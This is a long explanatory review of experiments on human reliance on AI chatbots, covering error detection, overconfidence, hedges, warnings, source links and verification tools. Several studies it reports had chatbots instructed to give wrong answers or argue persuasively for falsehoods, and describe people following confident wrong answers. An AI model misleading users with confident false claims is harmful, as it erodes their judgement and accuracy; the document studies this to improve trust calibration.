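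More recent experiments have measured whether people follow advice, which gives a rough figure for discrimination. If *a*ᵣ is the share of right answers that people follow and *a*_w the share of wrong ones, treating "follow" as high confidence and "reject" as low confidence reduces the AUC formula to

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + a_r - a_w}{2}$$

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which a model had low confidence and was right only 46 times. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment with 359 people. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, an AUC of 0.56.

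These figures are close to the 0.59 and 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found, but they measure something slightly different. A person can doubt an answer and still follow it because they have no better one, which would make the two rates more alike. Questions on which a model is unsure are also a harder test than a normal mix of questions. Still, these figures don't suggest that readers have become much better at spotting wrong answers.

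### Are rare errors harder to catch?

The best current models make few mistakes on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants. Those five models averaged 86% when a group counted only if the model answered all four variants correctly four times each.

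Chatbots are probably more accurate on such tasks in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had answered incorrectly. They are less accurate on obscure facts, and even Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong.

The remaining errors are hard to predict. Across 19 types of task, models tended to do well on the ones people found hard. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects, which models often got wrong. A user who expects a chatbot to fail where a person would will therefore often doubt correct answers and trust incorrect ones.

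Testing a chatbot on a similar question doesn't help much either. Among the top 12 models, when a group of four variants of a question contained any failures, all the failures were on one variant in 61% to 85% of cases. In those cases, a user who tried one of the other three would have seen only right answers.

Asking the same question again may also become less useful as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model in the test, had a 2.5% chance of making at least one mistake in four tries at a question, and a 2.1% chance of being wrong all four times. When it made a mistake, then, its four tries included a right answer only about one time in six. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, the chances were 47.4% and 16.4%, so the tries included a right answer in about two thirds of such cases. Users of the stronger model might still notice a problem if its wrong answers differed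 from one another.

Many of the errors were also small. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues had another model examine, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Hedges appeared in only 39% of the failures by Anthropic's models, 14% by Google's and 7% by OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't count hedges in right answers, so even the 39% doesn't show that hedging was a useful sign of a wrong answer.

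As a chatbot's mistakes become rarer, a smaller share of a reader's rejections are justified, even if the reader is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people rejected 39% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones. At those rates, if half the chatbot's answers are wrong, 63% of rejections are justified. If only 3% are wrong, 1,000 answers contain 30 mistakes, and the reader rejects about 12 of them along with 223 right answers, so only about 5% of rejections are justified. Someone who checked every answer they doubted would find nothing wrong about 19 times out of 20, and might reasonably stop checking.

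Research on older kinds of automation suggests that people stop checking systems that are usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which people were more likely to monitor machines too little when the machines were highly reliable. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes users of medical decision-support software as least likely to catch its errors when it has generally been reliable, they are multitasking, and their shift is ending.

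A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives attention a central role in explaining complacency, which appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that training and instructions couldn't prevent automation bias, in which people miss something because the machine didn't flag it or do something wrong because the machine advised it.

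The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, because an operator watching an autopilot may have nothing to do for hours, while a chatbot user asks a question and reads the reply. Someone who asks a chatbot for facts while writing a report is closer to the situation Parasuraman and Manzey describe, because writing and checking compete for their attention. Errors also differ in how easy they are to see. A reader can spot many of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* by looking at the picture for a minute, but even an attentive reader can't tell that a dissertation title is invented just by looking at it.

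Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked answers, for example by comparing them with other online sources. Such reports don't show how often people check or whether they check the answers that need checking. Yazan and colleagues found that whether people checked depended mainly on their existing views, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer's properties. If a long run of right answers builds trust, people will probably check less as errors become rarer.

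Most users would be better off with a more accurate chatbot even if they caught fewer of its mistakes. If a chatbot is wrong 40% of the time and a reader catches 39% of its mistakes, the reader accepts about 24 wrong answers in every 100. If the chatbot is wrong 3% of the time, a reader who catches no mistakes accepts three. The rule for acting on an answer implies that, at 97% accuracy, acting without checking does more good than harm on average unless the harm from a mistake is more than about 32 times the benefit of a right answer, as it easily can be with a wrong drug dose.

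## What does a confident wrong answer do to the user's own judgement?

People who can't tell whether a chatbot is right can still say they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people rarely do once they can get an answer from an AI, even when the AI is wrong and a mistake costs them money.

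### Giving up "I don't know"

The paper reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour the team wears in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so a language model is likely to invent them. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time, and never told participants which model it was. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

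The researchers wanted the advice to be wrong because following good advice is usually sensible. If the AI had been mostly right, they couldn't have distinguished over-reliance from a reasonable decision to let it answer.

In the first experiment, 314 people either answered alone or could send each question to the AI. Those answering alone declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those with access to the AI. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people and prerecorded AI answers. The rates were then 44% and 3%.

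The 812 participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people without AI averaged 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence was close to their accuracy. People with AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. If their ratings are read as probabilities, they were overconfident by about 66 points.

The table covers the three experiments that varied both access to AI and payment for accuracy. Each arrow goes from the result for people without AI to the result for people with it.

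| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined to answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In the first row, wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%. About half of the increase came from fewer people declining to answer, and the other half from fewer people answering correctly. So the AI filled gaps in people's knowledge with wrong answers, and also led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been right.

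People with access to AI seem to have copied its answers most of the time. In Study 2, they asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions when no money was at stake. The researchers had recorded three AI answers to each question. Two of those 18 answers were at least partly right by the researchers' own key, which accepts a green turtle for one film and a white football kit for another. The AI gave the kit a dark blue trim, but the real one is white and red. Someone who copied every suggestion would get between 6% and 11% right on average, which is about what participants scored.

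People may have abstained less partly because the AI saved them effort. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer, and some people who left a blank may not have wanted to think about the question. An AI answer gave them something to type, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer because no money was at stake.

### What money changed

The paid participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. This is the penalty of 1 from earlier sections, so they should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. In Study 2, paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 74%, so answering made sense given what they believed. This may be why the payments did so little to bring back "I don't know". By the payment rule, they would have lost about 38 cents each over the six questions, compared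 with 7 cents for those without AI.

Paying people made them rely on the AI less. Requests for advice fell from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. People with AI also gave more right answers when paid in all three experiments. Payment made no difference to the accuracy of people without AI in Studies 3 and 4, presumably because they knew no more about films when paid. People with AI could respond to payment by trusting their own memory over a wrong suggestion.

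Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often, but that AI would weaken this effect because a ready answer would be hard to resist. In Study 2, money raised abstention by 4 percentage points without AI and by less than half a point with it, and both changes were small enough to be chance. The researchers had explained the payment rule only once, at the start, so in Study 3 they repeated it before every question. They also dropped the confidence ratings because these might have encouraged guessing. Money then raised abstention by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it. In Study 4, the increases were 5 points without AI and 6 points with it.

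The prediction failed because payment increased abstention by roughly as much among people with AI as among people without it. The relative increase was larger for people with AI. In Study 3, payment more than quadrupled their abstention rate, from 1.7% to 7.8%, and raised it by less than a third among people without AI. Even so, paid participants with AI abstained far less often than unpaid participants without it.

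Study 4 also removed the choice of whether to see the advice by showing an AI answer beside every question, much as search engines now place AI summaries above their results. Abstention fell about as much as it had when people had to ask for the advice. An AI's opinion can therefore draw people into answering even when they didn't seek it out.

How much harm this does depends on the AI. The paper includes answers that several newer models gave to the same six questions in July 2026, and GPT-5.5 got five right. Participants who copied GPT-5.5 would have scored 83%, three times the score of people on their own. Their one wrong answer would have been that Monica rides a scooter, when she drives a blue Toyota Aygo. The experiments measure how much more likely people are to answer when an AI answer is available, but they can't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. Nobody has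 yet tested whether abstention falls as much when the AI is usually right, or when a mistake costs much more than ten cents.

### When the AI is right half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked through seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way.

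In the first experiment, the one with 359 people mentioned earlier, those who consulted the chatbot usually followed it even when it was wrong. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71% when the AI was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer incorrectly, although they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not reliably fall for people who happened to get more wrong answers.

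Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from "cognitive offloading", in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. Across the three experiments, participants followed the AI in 73% of the cases where they consulted it and it was wrong, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender.

That label is stronger than the data can support. Someone might study the AI's explanation carefully and still find it convincing. Many people also reach the AI's wrong answer by themselves, so some participants who "followed" it may have been going with their own first thought. The fall from 46% to 32% is better evidence of harm because it comes from comparing people who had wrong advice available with people who had none.

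If the AI was right half the time, access to it slightly improved overall performance, with people solving about 51% of the puzzles compared with 46% for those without it. Readiness to follow the AI badly hurt scores on the film questions but helped slightly on the puzzles. The two papers also measure different things. Shaw and Nave studied which answers people gave, and did not record whether anyone would rather have said "I don't know".

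In the second experiment, a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered everyone's accuracy, but there was no reliable evidence that it made people less selective about which advice to follow. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They were more selective, following 92% of the AI's right answers and 58% of its wrong ones, while participants without money or feedback followed 88% and 80%. The AUC, calculated with the formula used earlier for advice-taking, was 0.67 with money and feedback and 0.54, barely above chance, without them.

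The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Both may also have made people reason better in general. On a puzzle without AI, accuracy was 64% with money and feedback and 42% without. When the AI was wrong, it was 46% and 31%. So even with money and feedback, people did much worse with wrong advice than with no AI.

People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a reasoning test followed fewer. People who enjoy thinking hard were also somewhat less affected by whether the AI was right. One might expect the opposite from Price and Stone's work, where such people more strongly preferred the overconfident financial adviser.

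### Learning from an AI's mistakes

Users can learn from feedback how reliable a system is, and early work suggested that they react badly to confident errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with a simulated AI. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question with a fictional premise, the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were correct.

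One group had confidence figures that were a useful guide throughout. A second group had ten normal rounds, then five in which the AI gave wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, and then 45 normal rounds. The second group bet an average of five cents, compared with seven for the first group, and judged correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. After the bad rounds, the second group earned about 4.0 cents a round, while the first group earned 5.2. Right answers given with low confidence also reduced trust, but by less.

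One confident error had no clear effect on participants' later bets, while five lowered them by about 1.4 cents. Seven or nine errors did not lower them further. Participants later became better at judging the AI again, but their bets stayed low. In a version with maths and trivia questions, confident errors in one subject lowered bets on that subject by 0.9 cents and on the other by 0.5 cents.

These participants ended up trusting the AI less than they should have, since its confidence figures were as informative after the bad rounds as before them. But they couldn't know that the errors had stopped, so some caution was reasonable. In the game, they also saw a number for the AI's confidence and learned immediately whether each answer was right, which chatbot users seldom do.

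Newer experiments with real chatbots left out the numbers and, for some participants, the verdicts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 hard two-option questions in science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in most of the experiments. The researchers told the adviser to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to say false things. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants gave in.

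| Participant's view before the fifth conversation | Told the right answers? | Adviser had been always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Very unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People who learned the right answer after each conversation relied less on an adviser with a bad record, but they didn't learn as much as they could have. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer. Yet after seeing such an adviser fail four times, 61% of the unsure participants switched to its answer. Many of them were close to guessing, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

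Arguments may have helped the adviser keep persuading people despite its record of wrong answers. Some participants saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer without reasons. Among participants who were confident, right and given feedback, 6% followed an always-wrong hint, compared with 21% who gave in after a conversation. But good hints were also less persuasive than good conversations, so the results don't show that conversation made people worse at learning from the adviser's record.

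Trust in the AI was high from the start. In the last experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, participants gave in to the AI in 83% of first-conversation disagreements, before it had any track record. They gave in 90% of the time after it had given four right answers, a difference from the first conversation that could be chance, and 55% of the time when it had been right only half the time. However, the AI argued for the truth more often in the first conversations, and a fairer comparison that adjusts for this suggests that a good record raised trust from 74% to 90%. The record made little difference for human advisers, who were other participants following the same instructions. People gave in 51% of the time to advisers who had always been right and 45% of the time to those who had been right half the time.

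### Why everyday use teaches so little

Most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with a correct answer to check against. Jones and colleagues give several reasons. People usually ask about things they don't know, so they are badly placed to notice an error. The results of advice about money or diet may take months to appear, and even then the cause may be unclear. For example, someone who rewrites a job application on a chatbot's advice and hears nothing back can't tell whether the advice was to blame. Some historical, political and personal questions never get a definite answer.

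The rows without feedback in the table are therefore closer to everyday use. In those rows, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Participants noticed some of the errors. In the first conversation of the second experiment, the adviser disagreed with something they felt sure about, and they gave in to 88% of true claims and 54% of false ones. They also rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one. But when the always-wrong adviser next disagreed with them, on a question they were unsure about, they followed it as readily as the always-right one.

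Being confident in the right answer gave people some protection. Across the experiments, a false argument from an AI had an estimated 82% chance of persuading people who were right and 50% confident, but a 60% chance if they were 90% confident. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because these advisers were trying to persuade and ordinary chatbots seldom have instructions to defend a falsehood. The effect of feedback is more likely to carry over, because users need some way to discover errors whatever caused them.

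*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study based on users' own accounts, describes a loop in which people start with a goal, encounter hallucinations and gradually adjust their trust. But they can adjust only to the errors they notice. If a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and its user notices a quarter of the mistakes, the chatbot will seem to be wrong only 5% of the time. More experience would then make the user more confident in that underestimate.

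Yazan and colleagues found that when the chatbot in their study was wrong, people who were more familiar with chatbots, or who trusted them more, were less likely to reach the right answer. Familiarity may not have caused these errors, since people who are less critical of chatbots may also use them more.

Long-term use may also make people worse at judging claims on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a four-week study in which an AI helped people tell true items from false ones. They were more accurate with its help, but their accuracy on new items without it fell over the study. The fall was steeper on items judged just after using the AI (7.7 points per step, against 3.5 for items judged beforehand), so tiredness or short-term dependence may explain part of it. If the rest is a real loss of skill, regular users would become less able to catch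 errors without help.

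## Do hedges, warnings and verification tools correct people's trust?

People rarely learn from everyday use when a chatbot is wrong, so researchers have tried adding hedges, warnings, links to sources and buttons for checking claims to its answers. A good remedy reduces over-reliance without adding much under-reliance. Researchers can't tell this from average trust, because trust may fall whether people are rejecting wrong answers or right ones.

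### Hedges in the answer

A hedge alone can have a strong effect. Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on AI responses with different opening words. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's".

Hedges had much less effect at the start of a full answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer. Three of the four groups saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine but taken almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Half the answers began with a first-person hedge in one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and with an impersonal one in another, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everyone could also search the web.

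The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. The table gives their estimates of how often participants' final answers were correct.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
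| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| AI answers that never had a hedge | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Both kinds of hedge reduced over-reliance, but they also caused some under-reliance. An impersonal hedge on a correct answer lowered participants' accuracy by almost 12 points, because some of them rejected an answer they would otherwise have followed.

A randomly placed hedge can still help if it makes people check other sources. In the first-person group, participants said they searched the web themselves for about 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But even with a hedge, they did worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. AI answers seem to have replaced a lot of searching. People without AI reported searching the web for 93% of questions, compared with 19% in the group that saw AI answers without hedges.

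Whether a hedge does more good than harm depends on how often the hedged answers are right. If it lowers users' accuracy by *l* points on right answers and raises it by *g* points on wrong ones, it helps overall only when the share of right answers, *p*, satisfies

$$p < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

The first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI's answer was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong, so it helps overall if fewer than about 74% of the hedged answers are right. For the impersonal hedge, the loss was 11.7 points and the gain was 15.2, so its threshold is about 57%. Both hedges improved accuracy overall in the experiment, where 50% of the answers were right. But a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and hedges every answer would make its users less accurate. These thresholds are rough because the split between right and wrong answers was an exploratory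 analysis and its estimates are imprecise.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Over all eight questions, participants who saw first-person hedges were right 73% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw impersonal hedges and 64% for those who saw none. The impersonal group's improvement over no hedges could be due to chance. But impersonal hedges had the larger effect on the answers they introduced, lowering agreement from 85% to 71%, while first-person hedges lowered it from 80% to 73%.

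People may have taken "I'm not sure" as a sign that the system was weak, and so become warier of its other answers. Participants in the first-person group were more likely to attribute the hedges to the system's own limitations (21%, against 7% in the impersonal group), while those in the impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid them. A few participants thought the hedges were meant to protect the system from blame, and someone who believes that has little reason to check the answer.

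Xu, Song and Lee tested three levels of stated uncertainty with 156 people who played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with an AI's help. Medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than high or low uncertainty, however accurate the AI was. A moderate tone may be a good default for that sort of game. But this finding isn't evidence that people got better at spotting bad suggestions, since a constant tone doesn't distinguish them from good ones.

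Telling people how reliable a chatbot is, even with a number, doesn't necessarily change how much they trust it. Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, showed 606 people a video of a first responder using a chatbot in an emergency. Some learned beforehand that the chatbot was about 75% correct. Others also saw its statements in dark blue if it was about 75% certain of them and light blue if it was about 25% certain. Neither version significantly changed average trust.

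Reliability information may have improved people's estimates slightly in a way the average doesn't show. Participants without this information guessed on average that the chatbot was right 68% or 69% of the time, which was already close to the stated figure of 75%. But their guesses had a standard deviation of about 25 points, compared with 14 to 20 points among those who were given the figure, so the information may have raised some people's estimates and lowered others'. It would probably have had more effect if more people had noticed it, since only about half to two thirds of those who received it remembered doing so.

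Hedges can also keep people talking to a chatbot for longer. *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025) reports a Chinese experiment in which 547 people discussed a disputed scientific topic with a chatbot. Highly uncertain statements lowered trust in the content and its source but led to longer conversations with more turns. Whether longer conversations help depends on where the extra information comes from, because a chatbot that lacks a fact may just produce more text about it.

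### Warnings on every answer

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice is the same for every answer, it doesn't show which ones are wrong. If it makes an overconfident reader doubt every answer equally, their calibration will improve, but they won't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They can get better at that only if the notice prompts them to use what they already know or to look something up.

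Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, found a small effect that probably worked in this way. They showed 419 people 18 answers each, six true, six with subtle false details and six with obvious ones. GPT-3.5 wrote all three versions. In one example, the true answer gave a colour as white, the subtle version as "pale violet" and the obvious version as a brilliant neon green. For half the participants, every answer carried a warning that responses might contain inaccurate information. The table gives the average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

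| | True answers | Subtly false | Obviously false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning on every answer | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in the false answers and left belief in the true ones almost unchanged. Since every answer carried the same warning, readers must have used the answers themselves to tell which were false. They could do this because the questions were on general topics and many of the errors were blatant.

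The warning raised the share of subtly false answers that people rated as inaccurate from 25% to only 32%, and the share of obviously false ones from 48% to 57%. It made people more likely to click "dislike" on false answers, but it didn't change how often they clicked "like" or "share". Participants finished in about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would still work on someone who saw it every day.

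A disclaimer had even less effect in a German experiment with 508 adults. Participants read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and some also saw a disclaimer that its data sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. More than half of the participants failed a question about what they had learned about the chatbot's data sources, but excluding them barely changed the results.

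The sunscreen answers were all correct, so lower trust would not have been an improvement. The experiment suggests that people often ignore a general disclaimer, but it can't show whether one helps them reject errors. The apparent source of the information made a clearer difference than a warning about data quality. In a second experiment, with 1,059 people, participants trusted the same information more when it was attributed to a human scientist (an average of 5.64 out of 7) than to a chatbot (5.11).

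### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Unlike a general warning, an explanation or a link gives readers something specific to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations and links. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Each of Theta's answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

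| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

In the first row, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the wrong ones sounded more plausible. The researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run answered correctly, so how much each row differs from the first is more informative than the figures alone.

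Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but that difference may be due to chance. Explanations also made people less curious. When a right answer came without sources, 71% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

Sources helped in both cases, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Unlike a hedge, a source can contain the correct answer. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, and usually led to accurate information. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. That is plausible because sources also raised participants' confidence in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong.

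Most of the benefit seems to have gone to people who opened the links. When the AI was wrong, participants who clicked on at least one link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click and about 20% for those who had no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

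The best format for an answer depends on how often the chatbot is right. When the AI was wrong, users were most accurate with sources and no explanation, at 32%, compared with 23% when they had both. When it was right, they were accurate 80% of the time with both and 73% with sources alone. If those rates held for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, its users would be right about 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would be better only if the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time.

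Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which put the share at roughly half. Participants followed 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent.

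A contradiction is useful because it is evidence about that particular answer. In these materials, contradictions appeared in three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers and in no explanations of correct ones. Because the comparison covers only three questions, some of the difference may come from the questions. Although the passages were short and needed no special knowledge, most people still followed an answer that its own explanation disproved. Kim and colleagues suggest software that detects and highlights contradictions, which would help readers who don't compare the figures themselves.

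### Checking the answer

Asking the chatbot again is the easiest way to check, but it may only make people more confident. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. The participants then tried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

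Opening sources worked better in the same sessions. When participants checked the sources for a wrong answer, they reached the right answer seven times and kept the wrong one four times. They opened sources in about 64% of cases, compared with 26% in the online experiment. They were talking to a researcher on a video call, which may have made them more careful than they would be alone.

Verification buttons make this kind of check easier. McVerry describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found even such claims more credible when the assistant used a conversational style.

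Liao and Sundar also varied how people could verify the answer. One version had no verification feature, and another had a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. In a third, participants could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and in a fourth they had to click it before going on. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it.

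The result for people who clicked is hard to interpret because they may already have been more sceptical. A fairer test compares everyone who had a button with everyone who didn't. McVerry reports that people who could verify the information were more sceptical, so the buttons themselves probably had some effect. The version with a compulsory check would be especially informative because everyone had to click, but McVerry doesn't report its results separately. Because all the information was false, the experiment also can't show whether checking would have increased trust in a right answer.

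Other features can improve an answer but discourage users from checking it. Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions so they can fit the answer to the user's needs. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each use an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a smart lock installation. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement.

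People who answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading the answers, asked for fewer changes and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust would not have detected the change in behaviour.

Participants were more likely to accept an error in a part of the answer that the assistant had asked them about. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it, and then recommend an option that followed that preference but missed the deadline. People may have assumed that because the assistant had taken account of their wishes, it had got the rest of that part right.

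Both the correct and the faulty answers followed the preferences people had given, so personalisation did not indicate accuracy. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI. In a trial run with 21 people, six noticed an answer that broke a stated requirement, and only one noticed an answer that contradicted its source.

### What makes a remedy sort answers

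To help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, a remedy has to affect their trust in each differently. A general warning does this only if readers can already recognise some of the errors. A hedge can do it by appearing mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, and a source can do it by giving readers evidence beyond the chatbot's wording.

Whether a hedge helps can depend on which answers it's attached to. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and an impersonal hedge has the same effect as it did on the medical questions. If the chatbot hedges all 100, users will lose about nine right answers and correct about three wrong ones. If it hedges only 20, and 15 of those are wrong, users will lose fewer than one right answer and correct about two wrong ones. Some models can hedge this selectively on some kinds of question, as Tao and colleagues found, but many can't.

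A chatbot can cite sources without identifying which of its answers are doubtful, but sources help mostly when people open them. In the experiment with Theta, participants opened links for 27% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, so they weren't checking the wrong answers more often. In the medical experiment, hedges made people more likely to search the web, so hedges on doubtful answers might help people decide which sources to open. None of these experiments tested such hedges together with sources.

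## How do doctors tell patients what they do not know?

Doctors also have to give uncertain answers to people who mostly can't check them. Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues (2022) note in *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* that a third of the symptoms patients bring to primary care may never be explained. Medicine has developed a standard vocabulary for weak evidence and rules about what patients should hear. But doctors can only pass on doubts they have, and they are often surer than they should be.

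### Three sources of uncertainty

In 2011, Han and colleagues published a taxonomy that sorts medical uncertainty by its source: probability, ambiguity or complexity. In an invented example, a 60-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache. Her brain scan is normal, and the doctor thinks she has a migraine rather than bleeding around the brain.

Probability is the uncertainty that comes from chance. If 30 in 100 people with a patient's kind of migraine have another severe attack within a year, her doctor may know that figure exactly and still not know whether she will be one of the 30.

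Ambiguity means that the information is missing, unreliable or contradictory. For example, a woman with a headache might not be sure when it began, and a scan becomes less likely to show a bleed as the hours pass. Studies may also disagree about how many bleeds such a scan misses. The doctor then can't give a firm figure for the risk.

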